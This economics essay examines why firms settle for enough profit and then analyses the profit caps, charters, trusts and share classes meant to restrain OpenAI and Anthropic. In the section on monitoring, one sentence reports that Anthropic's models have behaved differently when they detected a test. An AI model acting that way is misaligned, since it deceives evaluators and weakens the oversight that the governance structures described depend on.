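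National figures can also hide what happens in a town. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter reported in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021) that local concentration was falling. When a national chain opens a shop in a town with three others, its national share rises, but the town now has four competing shops instead of three. Other researchers, using different retail data, find that local concentration has risen too.

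For a firm deciding whether to grow, the difference between these explanations matters less than whether its own customers would switch. The four leading firms have 30 percent of a typical retail industry, which leaves 70 percent for everyone else.

### Wider gaps between firms

Selection on productivity seems to have weakened in the United States even as concentration rose. Ryan Decker and colleagues found that since the early 2000s, higher productivity has brought young high-technology firms less extra growth than it used to. Efficient newcomers in the technology industry now put less pressure on inefficient competitors than people usually assume.

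*Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) uses Canadian tax records and reports another result that the theory does not predict. Firms' investment in fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, rises with productivity up to a point and then falls, so the most productive firms expand more slowly than those in the middle. Growth is therefore lower in industries where productivity differs more between firms, by 0.06 percentage points for each 1 percent increase in the spread. The most productive firms may have less left to build, or may be growing in ways that don't need buildings, but they are not using their advantage to take over as fast as they could.

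The evidence from Sweden fits the superstar account better. Kondziella (2026), in *Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion*, finds that firm sizes grew further apart between 1997 and 2017. Most of the increase was among firms of the same age, and it was concentrated among older firms, with no increase among young ones. Kondziella's model reproduces this pattern when the permanent productivity gap between firms widens, but not when expansion becomes cheaper or entry becomes harder. Permanent productivity differences take time to affect size, so strong and weak firms are similar in size in their first years but differ greatly after twenty.

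This is the slow kind of selection that Nelson and Winter described, and it changes market shares more reliably than it closes firms. The Swedish firms that fell behind were still in business when Kondziella measured them.

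## Firms that settle for enough

A firm can stay the same size for decades because it has no way to grow, or because the people who run it think it earns enough. Researchers can rarely tell which from its accounts alone. They get better evidence by watching how managers search for improvements, asking owners what they want, and finding cases where owners turned money down.

### The first satisfactory offer

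In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that people have too little information and computing power to find the best option in a complicated situation, so they simplify by sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard any price above $15,000 as satisfactory and take the first offer above that. The $15,000 is the seller's aspiration level. Simon later called choosing this way satisficing.

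A price of $25,000 is better than $16,000, but offers usually arrive one at a time, and a seller who has an offer of $16,000 doesn't know whether anyone will pay more. Even a seller who wanted every possible dollar would need to decide the lowest price to accept. Suppose one offer arrives each week for three weeks, each equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller has to take the last one if they refuse the first two. The last offer is worth $15,000 on average, so in the second week the seller should accept anything higher. A seller who follows that rule can expect $16,250 on average after refusing the first offer, so $16,250 is the lowest price to accept in the first week.

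A firm that stops searching may therefore still be maximizing, depending on how it sets its threshold for stopping. Simon showed in an appendix that a seller needs almost complete knowledge of future offers to calculate the best threshold. A satisficing seller instead starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts the price until an offer meets it. Simon expected aspirations to rise when people easily find satisfactory options and to fall when they don't.

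Richard Cyert and James March turned this into a theory of companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Their managers repeat four steps:

1. They set targets for such things as profit, sales and market share.
2. When a result falls below its target, they search for a remedy, usually close to the problem. If sales are down, they look first at the sales department.
3. They adopt the first remedy that closes the gap, and stop searching.
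4. They revise the target in the light of their own results and those of similar firms.

Departments often disagree. Production staff, for instance, want long runs of one product, while sales staff want variety. In this theory, the firm sets a minimum for each aim and deals with whichever one is currently falling short, without ever working out the best compromise.

### Targets that keep moving

The last of the four steps determines whether such a firm ever stops making changes. Suppose three firms each start with a yearly profit of $100 million. Their managers change nothing as long as profit meets the target. When they expect it to fall short, they search for an improvement, and each search permanently raises yearly profit by $10 million.

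The first firm always aims for $105 million. The second aims to match its own profit from the year before. The third firm and a rival each aim to match what the other earned the year before, and the rival started at $105 million. Bad weather costs the first two firms $5 million in years 2 and 4.

| Year | Profit with a fixed target | Profit when matching own last year | Profit when matching rival's last year |
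|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| 1 | $110m | $100m | $110m |
| 2 | $105m | $105m | $110m |
| 3 | $110m | $110m | $120m |
| 4 | $105m | $115m | $120m |
| 5 | $110m | $120m | $130m |

The first firm makes one improvement and never needs another. The second only wants to avoid doing worse than last year, but each bad year forces it to find an improvement. It keeps that improvement when the weather recovers, which raises its next target. The third firm and its rival keep overtaking each other. If this pattern continued for 50 years, the second and third firms would each be earning about $350 million and still looking for improvements.

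None of these managers looks for the highest possible profit, yet two of the three firms grow without limit. This growth depends on their searches for improvements always succeeding. If the second firm ran out of improvements, its target would fall with its results until its manager settled for less.

The important question is therefore where targets come from, but Keum notes that researchers have studied this much less than the effects of missing them. One clue comes from the survey by Graham and colleagues, in which executives named earnings from the same quarter a year earlier as their most important benchmark. This resembles the second firm's rule.

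Satisficing firms aren't necessarily cautious either. Suppose a firm earns $100 million, needs $105 million to meet its target, and can take a bet with a 40 percent chance of gaining $10 million and a 60 percent chance of losing $10 million. The bet loses $2 million on average, but managers who care only about the target will take it. If the firm already earned $110 million, the same managers would refuse an even chance of gaining $30 million or losing $10 million, because a loss would leave them below the target.

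Disappointing results can also make a firm expand. Kuusela (2017) reports that firms with spare money are more likely to respond to such results by buying other businesses and less likely to respond by selling some of their own.

### One price for every neighbourhood

Supermarket prices offer a modern test of whether companies stop at good enough. A chain with stores in rich and poor areas can usually earn more by charging different prices in them. Suppose a product costs the chain $1. At a price of p dollars, its store in a rich area sells 300 − 100p units a week and its store in a poor area sells 400 − 200p. The most profitable prices are $2.00 in the rich area and $1.50 in the poor area, which together earn $150 a week. If the chain charges the same price in both stores, the most it can earn is about $133, at a price of about $1.67, which is 11 percent less.

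In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found that most American food, drugstore and general merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, even though customers' incomes and local competition vary widely. In an early version, they estimated that this costs chains 7 to 9 percent of their profit, according to NBER's *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018). In the version published in 2019, they estimated that the median chain loses $16 million a year.

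Average prices differ between chains roughly as profit maximization predicts. Chains with richer customers charge more overall. Managers seem to find a price level that suits their typical customer and then stop, as a satisficer would. People in the industry told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that inertia and worries about the brand's image were common reasons for stopping there.

Other explanations fit too. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, examined the prices of close to 50,000 products in 17,184 stores belonging to 81 chains. They argue that a chain's data may be too noisy to show how customers differ between stores, which would make better prices hard for managers to find. Uniform prices can also reduce competition. Electronics chains that face rivals in most towns can earn more with a national price than with local ones, because a national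 price commits each chain not to start local price wars. The $16 million is an estimate of what a chain could earn if its managers knew local demand and their rivals didn't react.

Even if the whole loss is real, it is a poor measure of whether a firm has settled for enough, because a chain that forgoes $16 million a year may still be opening new stores as fast as it can.

### Founders who want to stay small

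Small-business owners can choose their goals more freely than the managers of a listed chain. Hurst and Pugsley (2011), in *What Do Small Businesses Do?*, used an American survey of 1,214 people who were starting a business, identified by screening nearly 32,000. Interviewers asked them whether they wanted the firm to be "as large as possible" or a size they could manage alone or with a few key employees. The interviewers also recorded up to two reasons each person gave for starting the business.

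| | All founders | Founders with revenue in 2006 | Founders with revenue in both 2006 and 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the largest possible firm | 24% | 23% | 28% |
| Median number of employees expected after five years | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Number expected at the 90th percentile | 29 | 24 | 25 |
| Gave a reason other than money, such as being their own boss | 50% | 54% | 52% |
| Gave earning an income as a reason | 34% | 37% | 32% |

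Firms mostly stayed as small as these founders expected. Another survey followed firms founded in 2004. Four years later, only 11 percent of the survivors had added more than five employees, and 4 percent had added more than ten. Founders who had started for reasons other than a new product or a good business idea were less likely to want growth and less likely to achieve it.

The survey question doesn't distinguish wanting a small firm from wanting little money. Two thirds of American firms with fewer than 20 employees are in 40 of nearly 300 industries, including law, dentistry, plumbing, car repair and restaurants. In many of these industries, a small firm may be the most profitable kind.

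The economist John Haltiwanger, who commented on the paper, pointed out that industries full of small firms also contain large and fast-growing ones. Retail has both corner shops and big-box chains, and a few firms create most of its new jobs. Since growth is possible in such industries, natural limits to size can't be the whole reason most shopkeepers stay small.

A later model by Hurst and Pugsley combines preferences and limits. People who value independence go into industries where firms lose little by being small, according to Chicago Booth's *Many Entrepreneurs Don't Need Subsidies*. The model also treats owning a business as a luxury, which people buy more of as they get richer. Someone with $2 million in the bank can more easily afford to give up $20,000 a year to be their own boss than someone with $20,000. This is what one would expect if extra money matters less to people the more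 they have.

Some owners also worry about how growth would affect their employees. Johan Wiklund, Per Davidsson and Frédéric Delmar surveyed Swedish small-business managers for *What Do They Think and Feel about Growth?* (2003). The managers' attitudes to growth depended strongly on whether they thought employees would be happier in a larger firm, and this appeared to matter more than the money they expected to make.

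### The olive mills of Jaén

People give up nothing when they answer a survey, so a stronger test is whether owners refuse a real financial advantage. Hundreds of families in southern Spain faced that choice for half a century.

*Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-controlled Firms* (Gomez-Mejia, Haynes and colleagues, 2007) covers all the olive oil mills in Jaén province from 1944 to 1998. Families owned 1,237 of them at some point. Any mill could join a cooperative, which offered a guaranteed price for olives, easier loans, technical help and large tax savings. Under the most recent law, cooperatives paid no tax for ten years and half the normal rate after that. They charged no entry fee and could rarely refuse an applicant.

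A family that joined gave up control permanently. It had to deliver all its olives to the cooperative and take its name off the mill. After a year it could seek one seat, but never more, on a board of eight to ten members.

Families rarely accepted. After adjusting for size, technology, rainfall and many other factors, the study's estimates imply that mills run by their founding family joined at less than 1 percent of the rate of non-family mills. The figure was about 2.5 percent for mills run by later relatives and about 4 percent where the family had hired a professional manager. Staying independent nearly doubled a mill's risk of failure in a given year, and independent mills tended to perform worse than they had in the past and worse than their competitors. When prospects worsened, families became even more reluctant to join.

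Gomez-Mejia and colleagues explain this with "socioemotional wealth", the value a family gets from its name, its influence and the hope of passing the firm on. The families were willing to risk the business to keep control of it, but they avoided other risks. Their mills' results varied less from year to year than those of non-family mills.

The study measured results in tons of olives sold, so it doesn't show how much profit the families gave up. Some may have stayed out because they overrated their prospects. They probably didn't have all the money they wanted either, since Andalusia had chronic unemployment and many founders had gone into business because they had no better job. They seem to have wanted control more than money. Such owners will refuse a profitable merger, but they may fight harder than a profit maximizer would to stay independent.

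### Families at the top of the stock market

Large family companies look much less like firms that settle for enough. Anderson and Reeb (2003), in *Founding-Family Ownership and Firm Performance*, report that founding families were present in a third of S&P 500 companies and held 18 percent of the shares in them. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, these companies performed better than the others, especially when a family member was chief executive.

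Villalonga and Amit studied Fortune 500 companies from 1994 to 2000 in *How Do Family Ownership, Control and Management Affect Firm Value?* (2006). They found that family ownership raised a company's value only when the founder was chief executive, or was chairman with a hired chief executive. Companies run by descendants lost value.

Morten Bennedsen and colleagues studied more than 5,000 successions in Denmark in *Inside the Family Firm* (2007) and found that appointing a relative as chief executive lowered the return on assets by at least four percentage points. Simply comparing heirs with outsiders could make heirs look worse than they are, because an heir may take over just when a company's best years are ending. The researchers therefore used the sex of the departing chief executive's first child to isolate the effect of choosing a relative. Families were more likely to appoint a relative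 if that child was a boy, and a baby's sex has nothing to do with how the company will be doing decades later.

Families that appoint a less able heir give up profit for something else, as the Spanish families did. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues also cite a study of 81 listed Spanish companies in which the family-controlled ones limited their growth and avoided debt. But the American results come from companies that were already among the largest in the country. They leave out founders who wanted to stay small, so they can't show what family owners in general want. They do show that a family-controlled company can perform at least as well as its competitors.

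### Patience and foundation ownership

A family that turns down a takeover or keeps its debts low may still be growing, only slowly. A firm that grows 4 percent a year is only about 50 percent larger after ten years, but more than ten times its original size after 60. In any single year, a patient owner can look the same as one who has refused growth. The patient owner will take any project that earns enough in the long run, though perhaps with saved profits instead of borrowed money, while the other turns down good projects even with cash in the bank.

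Some of the most patient owners are industrial foundations, which control a business and give money to charity or research. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* describes them as institutions with no owners or members. A founder who transfers a company to one can't take it back. The foundation may earn profits but can distribute them only for charitable purposes.

Denmark has more foundation-owned companies, relative to the size of its economy, than any other country. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) and an earlier version of the same research report that these companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than other companies. They commonly earn about as much as conventionally owned companies but grow more slowly and take fewer risks. Founders may have chosen foundation ownership for companies that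 were already sound, so it may not be the reason they last.

Slower growth hasn't kept Denmark's foundation-owned companies small. Thomsen (2013), in *Industrial Foundations in the Danish Economy*, estimates that they make up 5 to 10 percent of the Danish economy but account for most of its stock market value and most of its research and development spending.

Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is the best-known of them. Two rival Danish insulin makers, each with its own foundation, merged to form it in 1989. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds a little over a quarter of the company's shares but more than three quarters of the votes, so no one can buy the company without the foundation's consent. The foundation has used its share of the profits to fund a great deal of Danish medical research.

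The foundation intervened when Novo Nordisk lost ground. In 2025, after its share price had fallen by more than half from its peak, the company replaced its chief executive. The foundation then pressed for a faster and wider change of the board than the independent directors would accept. Most of them left, and the foundation's chairman took over. That autumn, Novo Nordisk offered about $10 billion for Metsera, a developer of obesity drugs, but lost to Pfizer.

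Carlsberg's foundation changed its rules to allow faster growth. The brewer's charter once required the foundation to own at least 51 percent of the shares. In 2007 the foundation adopted a minimum of 25 percent, while keeping its majority of votes through shares with extra voting rights. To see the effect of such a change, suppose a foundation owns 60 percent of a company worth $100 million and has no money to buy more shares. With a 51 percent minimum, the company can sell outsiders only about $18 million of new shares before the foundation's stake reaches the limit. With a 25 percent minimum, it can sell $140 million. In 2008 Carlsberg joined Heineken in buying the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

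A foundation's purpose can give it a reason to want more money. Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations* describes how these foundations both run companies profitably and give the surplus to society, particularly to science. Unlike a household, which can have all the money it can enjoy, a foundation that pays for medical research can always find another laboratory to support. So a company owned by a foundation may escape the pressure of the stock market and take its time, but still have an owner that is close to resource-hungry.

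### How long restraint lasts

Owners who choose to keep their firms small are easier to find among private companies. In *Small Giants* (2005), the journalist Bo Burlingham described 14 such companies that put other aims ahead of growth. He chose them because they had succeeded, so the book can't show how often the approach works.

Fritz Maytag, the owner of Anchor Brewing in San Francisco, decided in the early 1990s to keep it a small brewery. He sold it in 2010. The Japanese brewer Sapporo bought it in 2017 and closed it in 2023. Gary Erickson, a founder of the energy-bar maker Clif Bar, backed out of a $120 million sale in 2000 to keep the company independent, but he did not rule out growth. In 2022 the food company Mondelēz agreed to buy it for $2.9 billion.

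Anchor's history shows that restraint is fragile when it depends on one person. Suppose firms change hands every 25 years, and each new owner has an even chance of being as content as the last. After four changes, only one firm in 16 will have had content owners throughout. A foundation or a voting agreement like the one at Craigslist can reduce this risk, but most small firms have neither.

Contented firms are often partly protected from competition. A plumber with loyal customers nearby doesn't need to match the costs of a national chain. The olive mills had less protection. Nunez (2004) concludes from the same mills that cooperatives used their form of ownership to secure essential resources and acted as "predators" on other kinds of firm. This helps explain why staying independent was so dangerous for the families. They could put control first for decades, but fewer of their mills survived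 than if they had joined a cooperative.

An owner can also keep getting richer while the firm stays the same size. Suppose a contractor's business earns $300,000 a year, and the owner spends $200,000 and invests the rest at 5 percent. After 30 years the firm is no larger, but the owner has another $6.6 million. If the owner would go on saving no matter how large the total became, only the firm has settled for enough.

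The contractor, unlike a slack manager, would probably ignore a consultant who showed how to double the firm's profit by hiring 20 more people. But the contractor might welcome advice that raised profit without adding staff or hours, and most owners who want a manageable firm would presumably feel the same.

### What part of the economy they make up

No statistical office counts firms that have settled for enough, but American figures allow a rough estimate. Hurst and Pugsley report that in 2007 firms with fewer than 20 employees made up 90 percent of the country's 6 million employers. These small firms had about 20 percent of all employees and 15 percent of sales. If three quarters of them had owners who wanted a manageable size, as in the survey of founders, that group would account for about 15 percent of employees and 11 percent of sales.

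Another 21.7 million businesses had no employees but accounted for less than 4 percent of sales. Including them at the same rate raises the estimate for sales to about 14 percent.

The true figure could be higher or lower. It could be higher because firms whose owners want growth are more likely to pass 20 employees and leave the group, so the remaining owners may be keener to stay small than new founders are. The estimate also leaves out larger firms with contented owners, such as Craigslist with its 34 employees. It could be lower because some owners say they want a small firm only because they don't expect to build a large one. Counting only the half who gave a reason other than money reduces the share of jobs to about 10 percent.

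Family and foundation ownership isn't enough to count a firm among those that settle for enough. Villalonga and Amit cite research that found families controlled 44 percent of public corporations in 13 Western European countries, and families or individuals controlled more than two thirds in nine East Asian countries. These owners could choose restraint, and some do limit growth or debt. But we can't infer much about what owners want from the fact that they control a company, and the large family and foundation companies with the best records mostly kept growing.

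The estimate therefore depends heavily on firm size. Nine in ten American employers are small enough that an owner's wish to stay small would determine whether the firm tries to grow, but firms with at least 20 employees make 85 percent of employers' sales. Nobody has asked the owners of those larger firms the same question in a comparable survey.

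## Profit caps, charters and control at AI developers

The owner of a small firm can decide that it makes enough money. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, needed billions of dollars from other people, so their founders tried to use contracts and charters to restrain the companies. Such provisions may change what a company aims for, how much its owners gain, or who can stop it. Only a change of aim could make the company itself willing to settle for less profit.

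### A limit on investors' returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. AGI roughly means AI that does most valuable work better than people can. By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it announced a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit would own any profit beyond that.

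OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. To reach that limit in ten years, an investment would have to grow by 58 percent a year. Only about 6 percent of the venture investments in Horsley Bridge's records returned even ten times their cost, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became an extraordinary success. Its founders wrote that if they succeeded, they expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe investors and staff.

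OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press reports that the cap would instead rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, the cap would double about every four years, and an investment that grew more slowly would never reach it.

OpenAI's profit cap limited what investors could gain, but it gave the company no reason to earn less. The firm from the earlier examples earns its highest profit, $1,500, by making 50 units. Suppose its investors can take at most $1,000 and a charity gets the rest. Making 50 units is still best for the charity, which gets $500, and the investors still get their $1,000. The managers have no reason to stop at $1,000 as long as they answer to someone who wants the other $500.

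The cap also moved the residual claim from the investors to the nonprofit. Suppose investors are entitled to the first $1 billion a company earns and a nonprofit to everything after that. The company can either earn $1 billion for certain or take a gamble with a 50% chance of earning $1.8 billion and a 50% chance of earning nothing.

| | Certain result | Expected value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
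| Investors | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Nonprofit | $0 | $0.4 billion |
| Total | $1 billion | $0.9 billion |

The investors would refuse the gamble, but a nonprofit that cared only about its expected income would take it, even though the gamble loses $100 million on average. Capped investors are in much the same position as lenders, and the nonprofit is like the shareholders of a heavily indebted firm.

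OpenAI had other rules to stop its board from putting income first. Investors and employees signed agreements stating that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of principles, came before their financial stakes. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The Charter also committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A company that means this can achieve its aim by letting another project build AGI first, which no profit maximizer would accept. This commitment came much closer than the profit cap to giving OpenAI a satiable goal.

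In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how the board would have handled a dangerous product, but it shows that investors and employees could overturn a decision the board had every legal right to make.

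### Trading the cap for shares

In May 2025 Altman gave his reasons for a new OpenAI structure without the profit cap. According to Fortune (2025), he said demand for AI was much greater than OpenAI had expected, and easier access to capital would help it buy other companies and do "other normal things companies would do". He also said a public benefit corporation would be easier for outsiders to understand.

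OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025, turning its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27 percent (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

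Whether the nonprofit got a good price depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not published the details of its caps, but suppose they entitled investors to $1 trillion in total. The table ignores the roughly 2 percent of the equity that the nonprofit already held.

| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
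| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

On these figures, the nonprofit does better in every outcome up to $1.35 trillion, but gives up most of the very large profits that the cap had reserved for it. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The size of the warrant is secret, so outsiders can't calculate how much of those lost profits it would make up for.

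The warrant's tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of nearly 17 percent a year. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, argues in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the warrant may make the nonprofit favour speed when caution would serve the public better. Taylor presents the same incentive as an advantage, because the Foundation will have more to give away as the company becomes more successful. Like the Danish foundations that own companies, the Foundation can always use more money for its charitable work.

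### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with charitable work and no control over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee nonprofits on behalf of the people they are meant to benefit, objected to this and negotiated for most of a year. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions for Delaware's consent, which include these:

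- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

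Delaware's public benefit statute only requires directors to balance profit against other interests. The rule on safety decisions goes further by removing profit from the company's legal aims when directors make those decisions. They still balance profit against other interests when they set prices or choose acquisitions. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying.

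Altman or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can halt the release, but it has to be willing to overrule that decision. Its members may find that hard, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and can attend meetings of the company's board but not vote.

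Shareholders can also vote by a two-thirds majority to remove directors the Foundation appoints, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote, the Foundation's 26 percent stake means that owners of nine tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote together to remove a director without its support. The Foundation loses some of this protection whenever OpenAI issues new shares to others.

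Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, sued over its shift towards profit. His case failed in May 2026 because he filed it too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury reached this conclusion in two hours and the judge adopted it. The case therefore did not resolve whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to run it as a charity.

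### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Anthropic did not think this status was enough, because shareholders would normally still choose the directors. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have the power to choose most of the directors and have no financial interest in the company.

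Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed two days before its shares began trading in November 2026, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
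| T (one share) | The trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4 percent after the offering, but neither can vote those shares on ordinary matters. Public shareholders can vote, but they will lose whenever the founders' share is voted against them.

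The trust's majority on the board depends on a seat it doesn't fully control. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the trust fills three of the seven seats by itself and the general vote fills another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* In a dispute with the founders, the trust can be sure of replacing only three directors, one short of a majority.

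The founders can also help to abolish the trust, which requires the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita, the law professor who helped test the Business Roundtable's promises, told NPR that if the trust wanted to delay a model for more safety tests, the founders and employees could join forces to neutralize it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

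Any one founder can save the trust by refusing to end it. If each of the seven independently had an 80 percent chance of agreeing to end it, all seven would agree only about one time in five. People who have run a company together for years don't decide independently, so the protection is weaker than that, but it is still much stronger than a simple majority rule would give.

An earlier version of the trust's terms gave investors more power. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Under the terms NPR describes, investors who want higher profits can't remove the trust unless every founder agrees.

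The founders' control will eventually lapse. Their special share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven belong to the company that holds it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust's share does not expire.

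### The case for the structure and the doubts

Anthropic's leaders say they have already given up money for safety. In their letter to investors, quoted by Gadinis (2026), the founders wrote that the company held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". On the day of the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe.

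The law allows them to do this. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of ordinary corporations must focus solely on stockholders' wealth, while those of public benefit corporations must balance it against other interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the sale of Twitter in 2022 to show the difference. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors could hardly refuse, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken their opinion of him into account.

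A patient profit maximizer might also hold back a model. Gadinis points out that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which pay for predictability. A reckless release might lose Anthropic more business than it brought in. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, relies more on advertising, so it gains when a less restrained chatbot keeps people talking. Anthropic's past restraint therefore doesn't show how it would act if safety cost money even in the long run. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit is expensive.

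Anthropic's trustees will have only indirect influence. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who stresses that neither the trust nor its trustees make day-to-day decisions. Gadinis agrees that trustees who object to a decision would have to go to the trouble of removing directors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus giving the board the final say over whether to release a dangerous model.

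The trustees also need to know what is happening inside the company, because even independent trustees can't object to a danger that nobody has reported. Gadinis thinks monitoring is the weakest part of the structure, because insiders at failing companies usually know about trouble long before anyone else and often hide it. Anthropic warns investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of them.

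Tallarita also worries about the wealth of the decision-makers. Each co-founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. If delaying a model lowered the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose about $2 billion and the average employee $4.4 million. They may find such a loss hard to accept, even though they could bear it more easily than most people because they could still buy nearly everything they want. The staff who defended Altman in 2023 had valuable shares to protect.

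Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from a higher share price, whereas the OpenAI Foundation becomes richer when OpenAI does. That makes it easier for the trustees to say no, although they have less direct power over a release than OpenAI's safety committee. Frazier calls the arrangement a gamble on the character of five people. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their own successors.

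### Developers that founders control

Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable charter. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary for-profit corporations. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had dropped that status by May 2024. xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The table's voting figures for Alphabet and Meta come from their 2025 filings.

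| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The trust chooses most directors, with a founders' check on one seat. The founders' votes decide the rest |
| Google | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes |
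| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Musk, who controls SpaceX |

Founders keep control of such companies through shares with extra votes, which have become common. Lichtenberg reports that 41 percent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

This kind of control protects a company from investors but doesn't commit it to any other goal. Newmark and Buckmaster used theirs to keep Craigslist small, while Zuckerberg has used his to spend more than many investors wanted. Meta's virtual reality division lost over $60 billion between 2020 and 2024, and no shareholder could make him stop. A founder with most of the votes can be easier to satisfy than stock market investors or much harder, and can change his mind. At OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, someone other than the chief executive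 has at least a formal right to object on the public's behalf.

### Giving away very large profits

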